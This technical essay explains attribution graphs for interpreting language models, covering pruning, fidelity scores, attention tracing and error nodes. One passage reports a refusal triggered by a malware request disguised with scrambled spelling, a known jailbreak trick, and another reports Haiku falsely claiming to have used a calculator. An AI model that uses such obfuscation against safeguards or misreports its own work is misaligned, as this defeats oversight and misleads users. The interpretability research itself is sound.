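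At least under the published procedure, pruning can remove error nodes, because the pseudocode ranks all nodes together and makes no exception for them. But the pseudocode is evidently a sketch, and a working program has to correct two errors in it. The pseudocode gives output nodes an influence of zero, so a program that followed it literally would delete the outputs too. It also multiplies $B$ by the output weights in the wrong order for a matrix with targets in its rows.

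*DifFRACT*, the extension to image generators, uses the same thresholds of 80% and 98% but keeps every error node. This makes the graph larger but seems better for a reader who wants to know what is missing.

### Scoring a pruned graph

Simply deleting nodes and recalculating the scores would make pruning look harmless, because the remaining inputs would again sum to 1. Researchers avoid this by counting the removed nodes as errors. In the example, removing F2 means that L takes 0.5 from F1 and 0.5 from error. The replacement score falls from 0.55 to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Completeness falls from 0.75 to

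$$\frac{1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.5} = 0.60$$

The pruned graph still has 83% of the summed influence, but it has lost 27% of its replacement score and 20% of its completeness.

Ameisen and colleagues compared four thresholds on one acronym prompt.

| Node threshold | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

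Going from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. This is expected, since the method removes the least influential nodes first. At 0.7, the graph is about as small as the subgraph that Hanna and colleagues pinned by hand for the Dallas prompt, and errors and removed nodes make up 42% of the weighted inputs.

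These figures come from a single short prompt with an unusually clear structure. More generally, default pruning cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges roughly 500-fold, depending on the length of the prompt. If edges were spread evenly, removing nine in ten nodes would alone cut edges about a hundredfold, so most of the reduction in edges probably comes from removing nodes. The drop of about a fifth that Ameisen and colleagues report is in completeness, the more lenient of their two scores.

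The same thresholds give quite different results on image generators. *DifFRACT*'s graphs typically have 900 to 1,000 nodes before pruning, since each feature appears only once, however many parts of the image it is active in. Pruning leaves about 1 node in 2.4 and 1 edge in 10. Part of the reason must be that all the error nodes stay. The authors measure the effect of pruning by checking how far the remaining contributions fall short of the target feature's known preactivation, and find that pruning increases the relative error by about 4 percentage points. This test keeps the signs of the contributions, so it can miss a loss if the removed contributions cancel one another out. The increase is therefore not comparable to a 4-point fall in completeness.

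*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a different pruning rule. It applies per-layer transcoders to a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that accepts both images and text, and removes every edge whose absolute weight is below a fixed cut-off. This rule ignores where an edge leads, although a weight of 0.05 may be trivial for one feature and half the input of another. The paper lists only tokens, active features and outputs as nodes. Readers cannot calculate either score from a graph without error nodes, though it may look cleaner.

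### Losses before pruning

Even an unpruned graph contains the transcoders' reconstruction errors, which Ameisen and colleagues put at 11.5% for the 18-layer model's largest CLT and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's. If these percentages refer to squared errors, as the training objective does, Haiku's error vector is almost half as long as the vector the CLT should reproduce, since the square root of 0.217 is 0.47. For the 18-layer model, it would be about a third as long.

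The replacement model matches the 18-layer model's next token 50% of the time, which is a respectable result because this test is more demanding. The replacement model runs without any error terms, so a single bad reconstruction can change the answer, and the CLT wasn't trained on such distorted inputs.

The selection of passages affects this number. The researchers capped the model's confidence at 80% to exclude "boring" tokens, such as the second half of a common word. Those tokens are presumably easy for the replacement model too, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher than 50%. But the selection also excludes every case where the model was wrong, and those may be harder to reproduce.

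Ameisen and colleagues computed the graph scores on 260 short passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, excluding its books. One passage ends with "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled". On average, switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the unpruned graphs' scores more than any other change. Adding features also helped a lot, with diminishing returns.

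They illustrate the gap with the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone".

| Transcoders (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLT | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The published graphs for this prompt use the default pruning, while the averages are for unpruned graphs. The paper does not make clear whether these four scores are for pruned or unpruned graphs.

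The PLT and CLT have almost the same completeness scores but very different replacement scores. Path length may explain the difference. Suppose every node takes the same fraction $c$ of its input from nodes other than error nodes, and every path from token to output has $n$ steps. Completeness is then $c$, but the replacement score is $c^n$, because errors enter at each step. With $c = 0.78$ and four steps, the replacement score is 0.37, the same as the PLT's. With $c = 0.80$ and two steps, it is 0.64, close to the CLT's 0.61. Real graphs are not this uniform, but the scores are consistent with PLTs' tendency to produce longer paths.

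A low replacement score can therefore mean that the transcoders are poor or that the computation passes through many of them. For the same reason, the score penalizes models that actually compute in many steps.

A cap on feature nodes removes some features before the software calculates any edges into them. Hanna and Ameisen, who also used a cap of 7,500, thought the features beyond it were unlikely to matter. That is reasonable for short prompts, but it relies on an estimate of influence made before the graph is complete. Defaults also vary between copies of circuit-tracer. Version 0.5.0 of the fork caps feature nodes by default, but another copy of Hanna and colleagues' documentation gives the default as all nodes, so two people who leave every setting alone may get different graphs.

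Ameisen and colleagues use a similar shortcut for long prompts. They start from the outputs, repeatedly expand the most influential nodes found so far, and stop at a target number. While the search runs, they count nodes they have not yet expanded as errors. *DifFRACT* also includes these errors in the finished graph. Its search stops after at most 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on one H100, and the contributions of unexpanded features go into "truncation-error" nodes. A reader can then distinguish how much the limit left out from what the transcoders failed to reproduce.

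### Training less sparsely and pruning more

Researchers can get a small graph either by training transcoders so that few features are active, or by training denser ones and pruning the graph more heavily. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2, using transcoders with different levels of sparsity and pruning each set of graphs at various thresholds. When they scored the pruned graphs, they added the output of each removed node to the error node at the same layer and token.

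For a given final size, moderate pruning worked better than heavy pruning or none. A moderately pruned graph had a higher replacement score than an unpruned graph from much sparser transcoders. The researchers recommend training transcoders with about 5 to 10 times as many active features per token as the final graph should have, so a pruned graph with 20 features per token would call for transcoders with 100 to 200.

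This is probably because training has to find features that work across all kinds of text, while pruning can be tailored to one output on one prompt. A feature that contributes little to most reconstructions may still be essential to a particular answer.

On this evidence, a heavily pruned graph may explain more than a complete graph of the same size. The share of nodes removed is a poor measure of how much computation is lost. Anthropic's graphs are already at the upper end of the recommended range. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a tenfold cut would leave about 23.

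The comparison doesn't measure how denser training affects the features. If more of them are active at once, each may be harder to name. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an average in the low hundreds of active features, partly because early experiments at that level gave results they could interpret. A graph with a better replacement score but vaguer features might not be more useful.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that CLTs generally outperform PLTs, and this held in both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. The choice of activation function made less difference, although JumpReLU did best for CLTs.

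One alternative that takes less compute adds a "skip connection", a direct linear route from the transcoder's input to its output. In GPT-2, it reduced the reconstruction error of PLTs but did not raise their replacement scores, and in most cases lowered them. The researchers suspect that the skip connections pass on errors from earlier layers. Anything that helps match the MLP's output lowers reconstruction error, but the part that came from an earlier error does not count toward the replacement score. Judging these transcoders by reconstruction error alone would have led to choosing the wrong ones for building graphs.

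### A perfect score from uninterpretable nodes

The easiest way to get a perfect replacement score is to use the MLPs' own neurons as the graph's nodes instead of transcoder features. The neurons reproduce each MLP's output exactly, so they leave no error. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), full MLPs have a replacement score of 1.0 on 30 prompts, even though most neurons are polysemantic and far too many are active for anyone to read the graph.

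Comparing at equal sparsity is more useful. The paper restricts MLPs to their most active neurons and compares them with transcoders that have the same average number of active units, varying that number rather than the pruning threshold. In the practical range of 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the sparsified MLPs, but a set trained to keep a fixed number of features active did not. Ameisen and colleagues had found in 2025 that both CLTs and PLTs clearly beat neurons. The newer result suggests that the advantage depends on how the transcoders were trained, so it is worth checking for each set.

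Scores can also apply to something much coarser than the model's token-by-token computation. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, build graphs of long conversations in which each node describes a whole turn by the user or the assistant. They train sparse autoencoders on the average of the model's internal state over a turn, and adapt the completeness and replacement scores to these graphs. Their turn-level autoencoder reconstructs the averages well, with a normalized error of 0.097. On individual tokens the error is 1.799, worse than the 1.0 that a reconstruction of all zeros would get. Such a graph can account for most of the influence among averages and still contain almost nothing about single words. That is reasonable for studying tone or topic over many turns, but its scores shouldn't be compared with those of a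 token-level graph.

### What the scores cannot detect

Taking absolute values hides cancellation. Suppose one feature pushes a target up by 1.0, another pushes it down by 0.9, and an error node pushes it up by 0.3. The target's preactivation is 0.4, but without the error it would be 0.1, so three quarters of the net result comes from a node that nobody can interpret. The absolute values add up to 2.2, however, so the error counts for only 14% of the input, and the target contributes 0.86 to the completeness score. Conversely, two large error terms that cancel each other out would lower the score without changing the target.

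Pruning can also raise a graph's score, because Lindsey and colleagues merge removed nodes into error nodes before taking absolute values. Suppose a target receives +0.5 from one feature, +0.3 from another and −0.2 from an error node at the second feature's layer and token. The share of its input that does not come from error is 0.8. If pruning removes the second feature, the merged error is +0.1, and the share rises to 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83. It is unclear how often this happens in real graphs, but a pruned graph's score is not a strict lower limit on the full graph's score.

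More fundamentally, both scores compare parts of the substitute model with one another. The graph has no edges for effects on attention patterns or for the fact that some features are inactive, so the scores count these neither as explained nor as error. A graph can still have excellent scores when it misses the main step in a computation for either reason. Of the five kinds of loss between the original model and the reader's diagram, the scores for a whole graph measure only imperfect reconstruction, plus pruning if the software counts removed nodes as errors.

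Making the substitute behave more like the original does not necessarily raise the scores either. Lindsey and colleagues took a set of PLTs with skip connections for GPT-2 and trained them further, this time to make the replacement model as a whole match GPT-2's predictions. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when the probabilities are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The unexplained share of the MLPs' output barely changed, from 0.226 to 0.23, but the replacement score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705.

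The drop is small and comes from one experiment on one small model. The researchers gave up on the approach partly because of it, though they say a different balance between the two training goals might work better. It isn't clear they were right to trust the replacement score over the predictions. The extra training may have trained the transcoders to compensate for one another's mistakes, which would improve the final answer without making the individual steps more accurate. Or it may have improved the steps in ways the score doesn't measure. To tell which happened, someone would have to change features in the original model and check whether the graph predicts the results.

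Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to track whether their transcoders are improving and to flag prompts the method handles poorly, not as quantities to maximize. A low score is good evidence that a graph is missing a lot, and Hanna and colleagues warn that important mechanisms may not appear when much of the flow starts at error nodes. A high score is weaker evidence that the graph is complete, because some of the most serious omissions don't affect the score.

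## What is lost when attention is held fixed

Graphs built with fixed attention patterns don't show why the model attended to a particular token, which on some prompts is most of what a reader wants to know. This is one of the omissions that the scores can't measure.

### Two answers copied from the prompt

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph for this completion has a strong direct edge to the output from "Sally" features at the token where the name first appears. The edge is correct, since the model did copy the name, but a person could have guessed that from the prompt. The graph doesn't show why the model copied "Sally" rather than, say, "visiting".

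The graph for a multiple-choice question leaves out more. The prompt asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the graph, "B" features on the letter in the prompt feed the output, either directly or through "say B" features at the end. The model must have distinguished 1945 from the other two years, but no path in the graph shows how. If 1945 had been option C, the graph would presumably look much the same, with "C" in place of "B".

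Four months after the first graphs appeared, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) returned to both prompts in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The team, which includes several of the method's inventors, notes that the original paper acknowledged that the missing information makes graphs "useless" for many prompts. They don't estimate how common such prompts are, though any task that involves finding something in the text and repeating it seems a likely candidate.

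The graphs also don't show which attention heads carried information between two tokens, because an edge between those tokens adds up the contributions of every head that did.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

An attention head gives a score to every token it could draw on. The score depends on the residual stream $x_q$ at the query token, which receives the information, and on the residual stream $x_k$ at the key token, which may supply it:

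$$s_{q,k} = (W_Q x_q)^\top (W_K x_k) = x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

The softmax function then converts the scores of all the candidate tokens into the attention pattern. Softmax is hard to decompose, but if both residual streams are sums, the score simply multiplies out into one term for each pair of parts, just as $(a+b)(c+d) = ac + ad + bc + bd$.

Kamath and colleagues obtain such sums from sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder writes each residual stream as a set of feature vectors $f$ scaled by their activations $a$, plus a constant bias $b$ and an error $e$ for whatever it failed to reconstruct:

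$$x_q = \sum_i a_i f_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j f_j + b + e_k$$

Multiplying these out gives

$$\begin{aligned}
s_{q,k} ={}& \sum_{i,j} a_i a'_j\, f_i^\top W_{QK} f_j \\
&+ \sum_i a_i\, f_i^\top W_{QK}\, b + \sum_j a'_j\, b^\top W_{QK} f_j + b^\top W_{QK}\, b \\
&+ \sum_i a_i\, f_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_k + \sum_j a'_j\, e_q^\top W_{QK} f_j + b^\top W_{QK}\, e_k + e_q^\top W_{QK}\, b + e_q^\top W_{QK}\, e_k
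\end{aligned}$$

The top line contains the pairs of features, the middle line contains the terms with a bias but no error, and the bottom line contains every term with an error. The terms add up exactly to the score. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution, and they list the terms by size to show which pairs matter most.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one feature is active at each token. The query feature has an activation of 2, the key feature has an activation of 3, and $f_i^\top W_{QK} f_j$ is 0.5. The pair then contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0. The full score might break down as follows:

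| | Key feature | Key bias | Key error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query feature | 3.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Query bias | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Query error | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The nine numbers add up to 4.0, and three quarters of that comes from the pair of features. The 0.9 below that entry means the head tends somewhat to attend to the key feature regardless of what is active at the query token. If the query feature were inactive, the top row would vanish and the score would fall to 1.2. The five error terms add up to only −0.2, but their absolute values add up to 1.0, so larger effects can cancel out and leave a small net error.

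In practice, many models rescale the residual stream before computing the score, so the feature vectors need the same rescaling. Many also use rotary position embeddings, which change the matrix according to the two tokens' positions. The score then depends partly on position, and no feature in the residual stream accounts for that part.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

A QK attribution explains one head's score for one pair of tokens, but even the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads. A reader therefore needs to know which heads contributed to a given edge.

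This is difficult in a transcoder graph because an edge can span many layers. At each layer, information can pass through an attention head or stay in the residual stream. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 choices at each layer, so a single edge spanning five layers has $13^5$, or 371,293, combinations, without counting the different tokens that the information could pass through. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

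Kamath and colleagues avoid it by placing features at every layer. Each edge then connects adjacent layers, so information can't pass through a chain of heads without passing through a feature in between. Several heads in the same layer may still contribute. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$, which they call its head loading, is

$$a_s\,a_t\,\left(v_t^\top W_{OV}^h\,v_s\right)\alpha^h_{t,s}$$

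where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the features' decoder vectors, $W_{OV}^h$ determines what the head copies, and $\alpha^h_{t,s}$ is how strongly the target's token attends to the source's. A head has a large loading only if it attends to the right token and also copies something that matters to the target. Adding up the loadings of all the heads gives the part of the edge that runs through attention. The rest runs through the MLP or straight up the residual stream.

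To place these features, the team tried training a transcoder-like replacement for each attention layer, autoencoders on the attention layers' outputs, and autoencoders on the residual stream. They chose the residual stream because the other two methods accumulated errors from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

Unlike transcoders, autoencoders leave the original MLPs in place, so edges through an MLP are no longer linear and the researchers have to approximate them with gradients. Those approximations may hold only for the prompt in question, or may be impossible to interpret. The new graphs therefore explain attention much better than the old ones, but explain the MLPs less reliably.

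### What the method found on these prompts

In the Aunt Sally example, a small set of heads carried the name from its first appearance to the second "Aunt". Their QK attributions suggest two overlapping attention patterns, one to any name and one to names of aunts and uncles.

That explanation works only if the token "Sally" already contains the information that this is an aunt's name. An earlier set of heads supplies that information by copying "Aunt" one token forward. Their scores come mostly from "first name" features at the query token and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the key token. Together, the two steps are a form of induction, which lets a model continue a repeated sequence. Researchers had identified induction heads years earlier, but the QK attributions show which features these heads respond to.

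To test this account, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only when calculating the selected heads' scores. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to make this change in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, and they suspect this is because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending to the name. When they held the other heads' patterns fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough. If later heads do compensate, some heads that can produce "Sally" don't attend to the name on the original prompt. These backup heads would have no loading there, so even the extended graph would omit them.

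Simple labels leave out a lot, as an example with a longer name shows. When the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". "Mary" features at the query interact with features for the token after "Mary". Separately, "name of aunt or uncle" features at the two tokens interact with each other. Combinations across the two pairs contribute little. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a "dramatic oversimplification", since several other interactions also contribute.

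Their hypothesis for the World War II question, from their earlier work, was that a "correct answer" feature is active at 1945 and that the final token attends to whichever option has that feature. The QK attributions supported this. Part of the score comes from the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. In the invented example, the bias corresponds to the 0.9 and the multiple-choice feature to the 3.0.

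The researchers then reduced the "correct answer" features on option B, either alone or while adding them to option A or C, and report that the results validated the mechanism. But they could not fully explain where these features came from. The graph suggests that the features combine information about 1945 as the end of the war with features from the question, but error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. The extended graph therefore shows that the model chose B because it had marked 1945 as correct, but leaves largely unexplained how it identified 1945 as correct.

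Sometimes the choice of head is the key step. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that lead to the answer get strong input from the "banana" token, much of it from generic features of nouns. Kamath and colleagues couldn't see from those features why the answers differed, because the difference was in the heads. Heads they call concordance heads attend to "banana" when the color fits, and discordance heads attend to it when the color doesn't. An ordinary graph hides this difference because it adds all heads together.

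The researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in these heads' query inputs, and the answer changed from yes to no. Scaling the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. They found no clear evidence that the model first recalls a banana's color and then compares it with the claim, although many readers of an ordinary graph would probably have assumed it did.

### Competition between tokens

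A QK attribution explains a score, but attention depends on how that score compares with the others. Suppose the head can attend to only two tokens, the one in the example with a score of 4.0 and another with a score of 2.0. Softmax gives the first token $e^4/(e^4+e^2)$, or 88%, of the attention. If the second token's score rises to 5.0, the first token's share falls to 27%, even though all nine terms in the table are unchanged.

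Kamath and colleagues can also calculate positive and negative attributions for the rivals, but they have no automatic way to find those that matter. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) found that negative terms help determine when a head does not attend strongly to any token, although its tracing method followed only positive contributions.

The problem was still open in May 2026, when *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for studying individual attention heads. The researchers had so far examined only one pair of tokens at a time. They point out that a head might attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise, a rule that no single pair would reveal.

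To test one attention head, the researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's token to the foreign city than to any of the others. After subtracting the averages, the mean cosine similarity between the head's query vectors for countries and its key vectors for cities was −0.47 for a country's own cities and +0.01 for cities elsewhere. The foreign city apparently gets the most attention because the head suppresses attention to the country's own cities. A QK attribution for the foreign city alone would contain little that explains why the head attends to it.

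Luger and colleagues also show that a head's role on one prompt can be a poor guide to what it does on others. They reexamined the head that selects multiple-choice answers and found no multiple-choice questions among its top examples. The head seems to help the model repeat earlier content more generally, by identifying what the model is about to mention. Another head links the two parts of years such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". Based on individual attributions, it appeared to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

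People can now check such labels on open models. In June, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia had added the tool for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

Another gap concerns position. If a story mentions several people with titles, the "previous token" step in the Aunt Sally mechanism should pick the nearest title. Kamath and colleagues left how it does this for later work.

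### Replacing attention with sparse units

QK attribution keeps the model's own heads. OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, instead replaces them with simpler units, much as transcoders replace MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the replacement low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. The team replaces the heads because one head can have several unrelated functions, and a function may be spread across several heads.

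Each Lorsa unit is an attention head that reads and writes in only one direction. Its activation at token $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_{j \leq i} \alpha_{i,j}\,(w_v \cdot x_j)$$

and its output is $z_i$ times a fixed vector. At each token, only the units with the largest activations contribute. Training minimizes the squared difference between their combined output and that of the original attention layer. Since $z_i$ is a sum over tokens, a reader can see how much of the activation came from each one.

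For Pythia-160M, a small open model, the researchers replaced the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000 units, of which 64 are active at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced 32 heads per layer with about 32,000 units, of which 128 are active at a time. Groups of 64 or 128 units share the weights that determine where they attend, so the units are not fully independent. Giving each unit its own, smaller set of these weights made the replacement noticeably less accurate.

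On the prompt "36+62=", Llama's Lorsa units identify each number in combination. One responds to first numbers between 27 and 43, another to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three descriptions. In an automated test of how easy units are to interpret, He and colleagues compared Lorsa with autoencoders on Pythia-160M. Lorsa did better in 6 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

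About a quarter of the units Lorsa learns draw on more than one of the original heads, which He and colleagues take as evidence that models spread functions across heads. A year later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no confirmed example of this in a real language model. The two findings are compatible, because a unit could span several heads as a result of how Lorsa was trained. To settle the question, someone would have to show that the heads involved make sense together but not separately.

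Luger and colleagues also object that giving each unit a single output direction splits behaviors that may belong together. For example, He and colleagues list separate units for induction on "ve", on last names and on abbreviations, although one general copying mechanism might explain all three. The part of each unit that determines where it attends is as hard to interpret as in an ordinary attention head.

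According to *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS's software package for this research, the team combined Lorsa with transcoders in February 2026 to form complete replacement models, in which sparse units replace both the attention layers and the MLPs. These models supply the attention nodes of the Qwen3-1.7B graphs in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, where each triangle is a Lorsa unit. A unit's example texts show which tokens it draws on, and its side panel ranks query and key features individually and in pairs. Lin and colleagues used the Dallas prompt to demonstrate the new graphs. The label "16k - k64" on the Lorsa sets, as in Neuronpedia's *15-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64*, apparently means about 16,000 units per layer with 64 active per token.

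Neither OpenMOSS's package page nor Neuronpedia's introduction to these graphs gives a fidelity score. This is a serious gap because replacing attention adds a second source of reconstruction error to every layer. In the simplified calculation used earlier, a path with two steps that each keep 80% of the input free of error has a replacement score of 0.64. Adding two attention steps of the same quality would reduce it to 0.41. The real figures could be much better or worse, but Kamath and colleagues had trouble with accumulating errors, which suggests the risk is real.

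He and colleagues report that Lorsa's errors resemble those of autoencoders trained on the same attention layers, in both size and direction, so the two methods may be missing the same things. They also found that most of Lorsa's units were inactive. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), also from OpenMOSS, attributes this partly to starting training from random weights. Starting from the directions that the attention layers actually use sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved reconstruction.

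In 2025, He and colleagues also failed to find Lorsa units whose output determines where later units attend. The Aunt Sally mechanism depends on such a link, because one set of heads writes the information that determines where another set attends. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, they report that a first attempt to replace every part of a toy transformer revealed clean circuits. This is encouraging, but a full language model is a much harder test.

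### Training a model to attend to less

A third approach changes the model so that there is less attention to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate between every pair of tokens in every head. If the gate is closed, no information passes. Further training then closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's prediction loss below a set limit:

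$$\min \sum_l \mathbb{E}\left[|A_l|\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \leq \tau$$

Here $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, CE is the prediction loss, and $\tau$ is the limit. In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the possible links between tokens remained active, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, 0.44% remained, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

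To see how this affects attribution graphs, the researchers trained CLTs for the original and sparse versions of GPT-2, with replacement scores above 0.8, and compared ten pruned graphs. The sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs (links between two tokens within a head) to account for 90% of the effect along an edge. Tracing attention for one graph took several minutes instead of several hours, because a closed gate contributes exactly zero and the software can skip it.

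On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the output "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Draye and colleagues consider their results consistent with Kamath and colleagues' study of a similar French prompt in Haiku. Both models use the word "opposite" to direct attention, but apparently in different ways. In Haiku, suppressing "opposite" features at the query token made the model suggest synonyms of "small", whereas in the sparse GPT-2 the "opposite" features act mainly at the key token.

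One objection is that the graph now describes a different model. Draye and colleagues compared the sparse and original versions of GPT-2 on two standard tasks. The most important heads overlapped by about 40–50%, but individual attention links overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The researchers accept that the sparse model is not simply a pruned version of the original, and say they aimed to preserve only the original's performance, not its circuits.

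That is a reasonable goal for someone who plans to use the sparse model, since its graphs describe the model they will run. It helps much less in explaining why the original GPT-2 gave a particular answer. Because the links overlap so little, a mechanism found in the sparse model is only a hypothesis about the original. Testing it there means going back to the forty or more heads that the training was supposed to avoid.

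## What error nodes and inactive features hide

An attribution graph treats every error node as a fixed input, like a prompt token. An error node represents the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder missed. In the model, that part depends on the MLP's whole input, including the effects of earlier features. The software stores only its value, so tracing stops there. If an early feature affects the answer through something the transcoder doesn't capture, the graph attributes that effect to an error node.

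The damage an error node does depends on where it is in the graph. Suppose an output depends on a chain of four features, each of which gets all its input from the one before. The first feature gets 10% of its input from a word in the prompt and 90% from an error node. Four of the five nodes with inputs are fully explained, so the completeness score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.82. But only 10% of the influence on the output starts from the prompt, so the replacement score is 0.10. Almost the whole graph looks well explained, but the reader can't see most of what activated the first feature. If the error node instead supplied 90% of the output's input directly, the replacement score would still be 0.10, but completeness would fall to 0.36 and the gap would be obvious.

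Per-layer transcoders are especially prone to such breaks. They produce long runs of similar features, and a reader can't trace a run back past a gap. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking" and list a lower risk of it as one advantage of cross-layer transcoders.

### A refusal with no visible source

In one case that Ameisen and colleagues describe, error nodes hid the most important part of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malicious software in which scrambled spelling and capitals disguised the key words. The graph contains refusal-related features at the start of the assistant's turn, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

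At least two explanations fit this graph, and the graph can't distinguish between them. The model may have decoded the words and detected a harmful request, or it may have reacted to the scrambling, a familiar trick for getting around safety training. In the second case, it would probably also refuse a harmless request scrambled the same way, and sending one would test this.

Ameisen and colleagues aren't surprised by the errors, because the prompt is so unlike typical text that the transcoder was likely to reconstruct it poorly. This is a serious problem for safety research, since attempts to manipulate a model often use strange prompts, which are the ones researchers most want to understand.

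A single prompt can show that this failure occurs, but not how often. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues, which draws largely on work with small open models, reports that "in many cases" error nodes were too prevalent for researchers to trace the important circuits, but it gives no count. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, estimate that graphs of Haiku gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They don't say how many of the other prompts failed because of errors rather than fixed attention or something else.

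Errors also make it risky to draw conclusions from what a graph lacks. When Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, the researchers found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. Haiku also claimed to have worked out the cosine of 23423 with a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the researchers thought the model was guessing, but they couldn't rule out a computation that the graph had missed.

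### What reconstruction errors contain

The experiments that look inside reconstruction errors mostly use sparse autoencoders, not transcoders, so the numbers below may not carry over to attribution graphs.

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested whether errors are harmless noise in GPT-2 small, using 2 million tokens of text. Gurnee replaced the residual stream at one layer at a time with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and then with a random point equally far from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point, measured by KL divergence. The ratio stayed above two at the altered token when Gurnee changed only one token, so errors building up across the prompt could not explain the difference.

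Random points were a misleading comparison, because models are insensitive to small changes in most directions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, used a more realistic baseline that moves the vector in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Compared with this baseline, the errors no longer had an abnormally large effect. The two results together suggest that autoencoder errors are not uniquely harmful but still affect the model's output, and that an error can matter about as much as a real change in content of the same size.

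Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked what the errors consist of. They split each error into a part that a linear function of the original vector $x$ can predict and a remainder:

$$x - \text{SAE}(x) = Bx + r(x)$$

Here $\text{SAE}(x)$ is the reconstruction, $B$ is a matrix fitted to predict the error, and $r(x)$ is the remaining error. The researchers fitted $B$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others, using autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The linear prediction explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder.

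The linear part probably includes features that the autoencoder has not yet learned. It shrank as dictionaries grew, whereas the remainder in the middle layers stayed about the same size when the number of active features was fixed. Engels and colleagues also trained a new autoencoder on each part. These left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the remainder, and the remainder's features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are modest, but they support the same interpretation. Both parts worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the remainder still matters.

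Some of this probably applies to transcoders too. Adding skip connections to GPT-2's per-layer transcoders lowered their reconstruction error, so at least part of the original error was a linear function of the transcoders' input.

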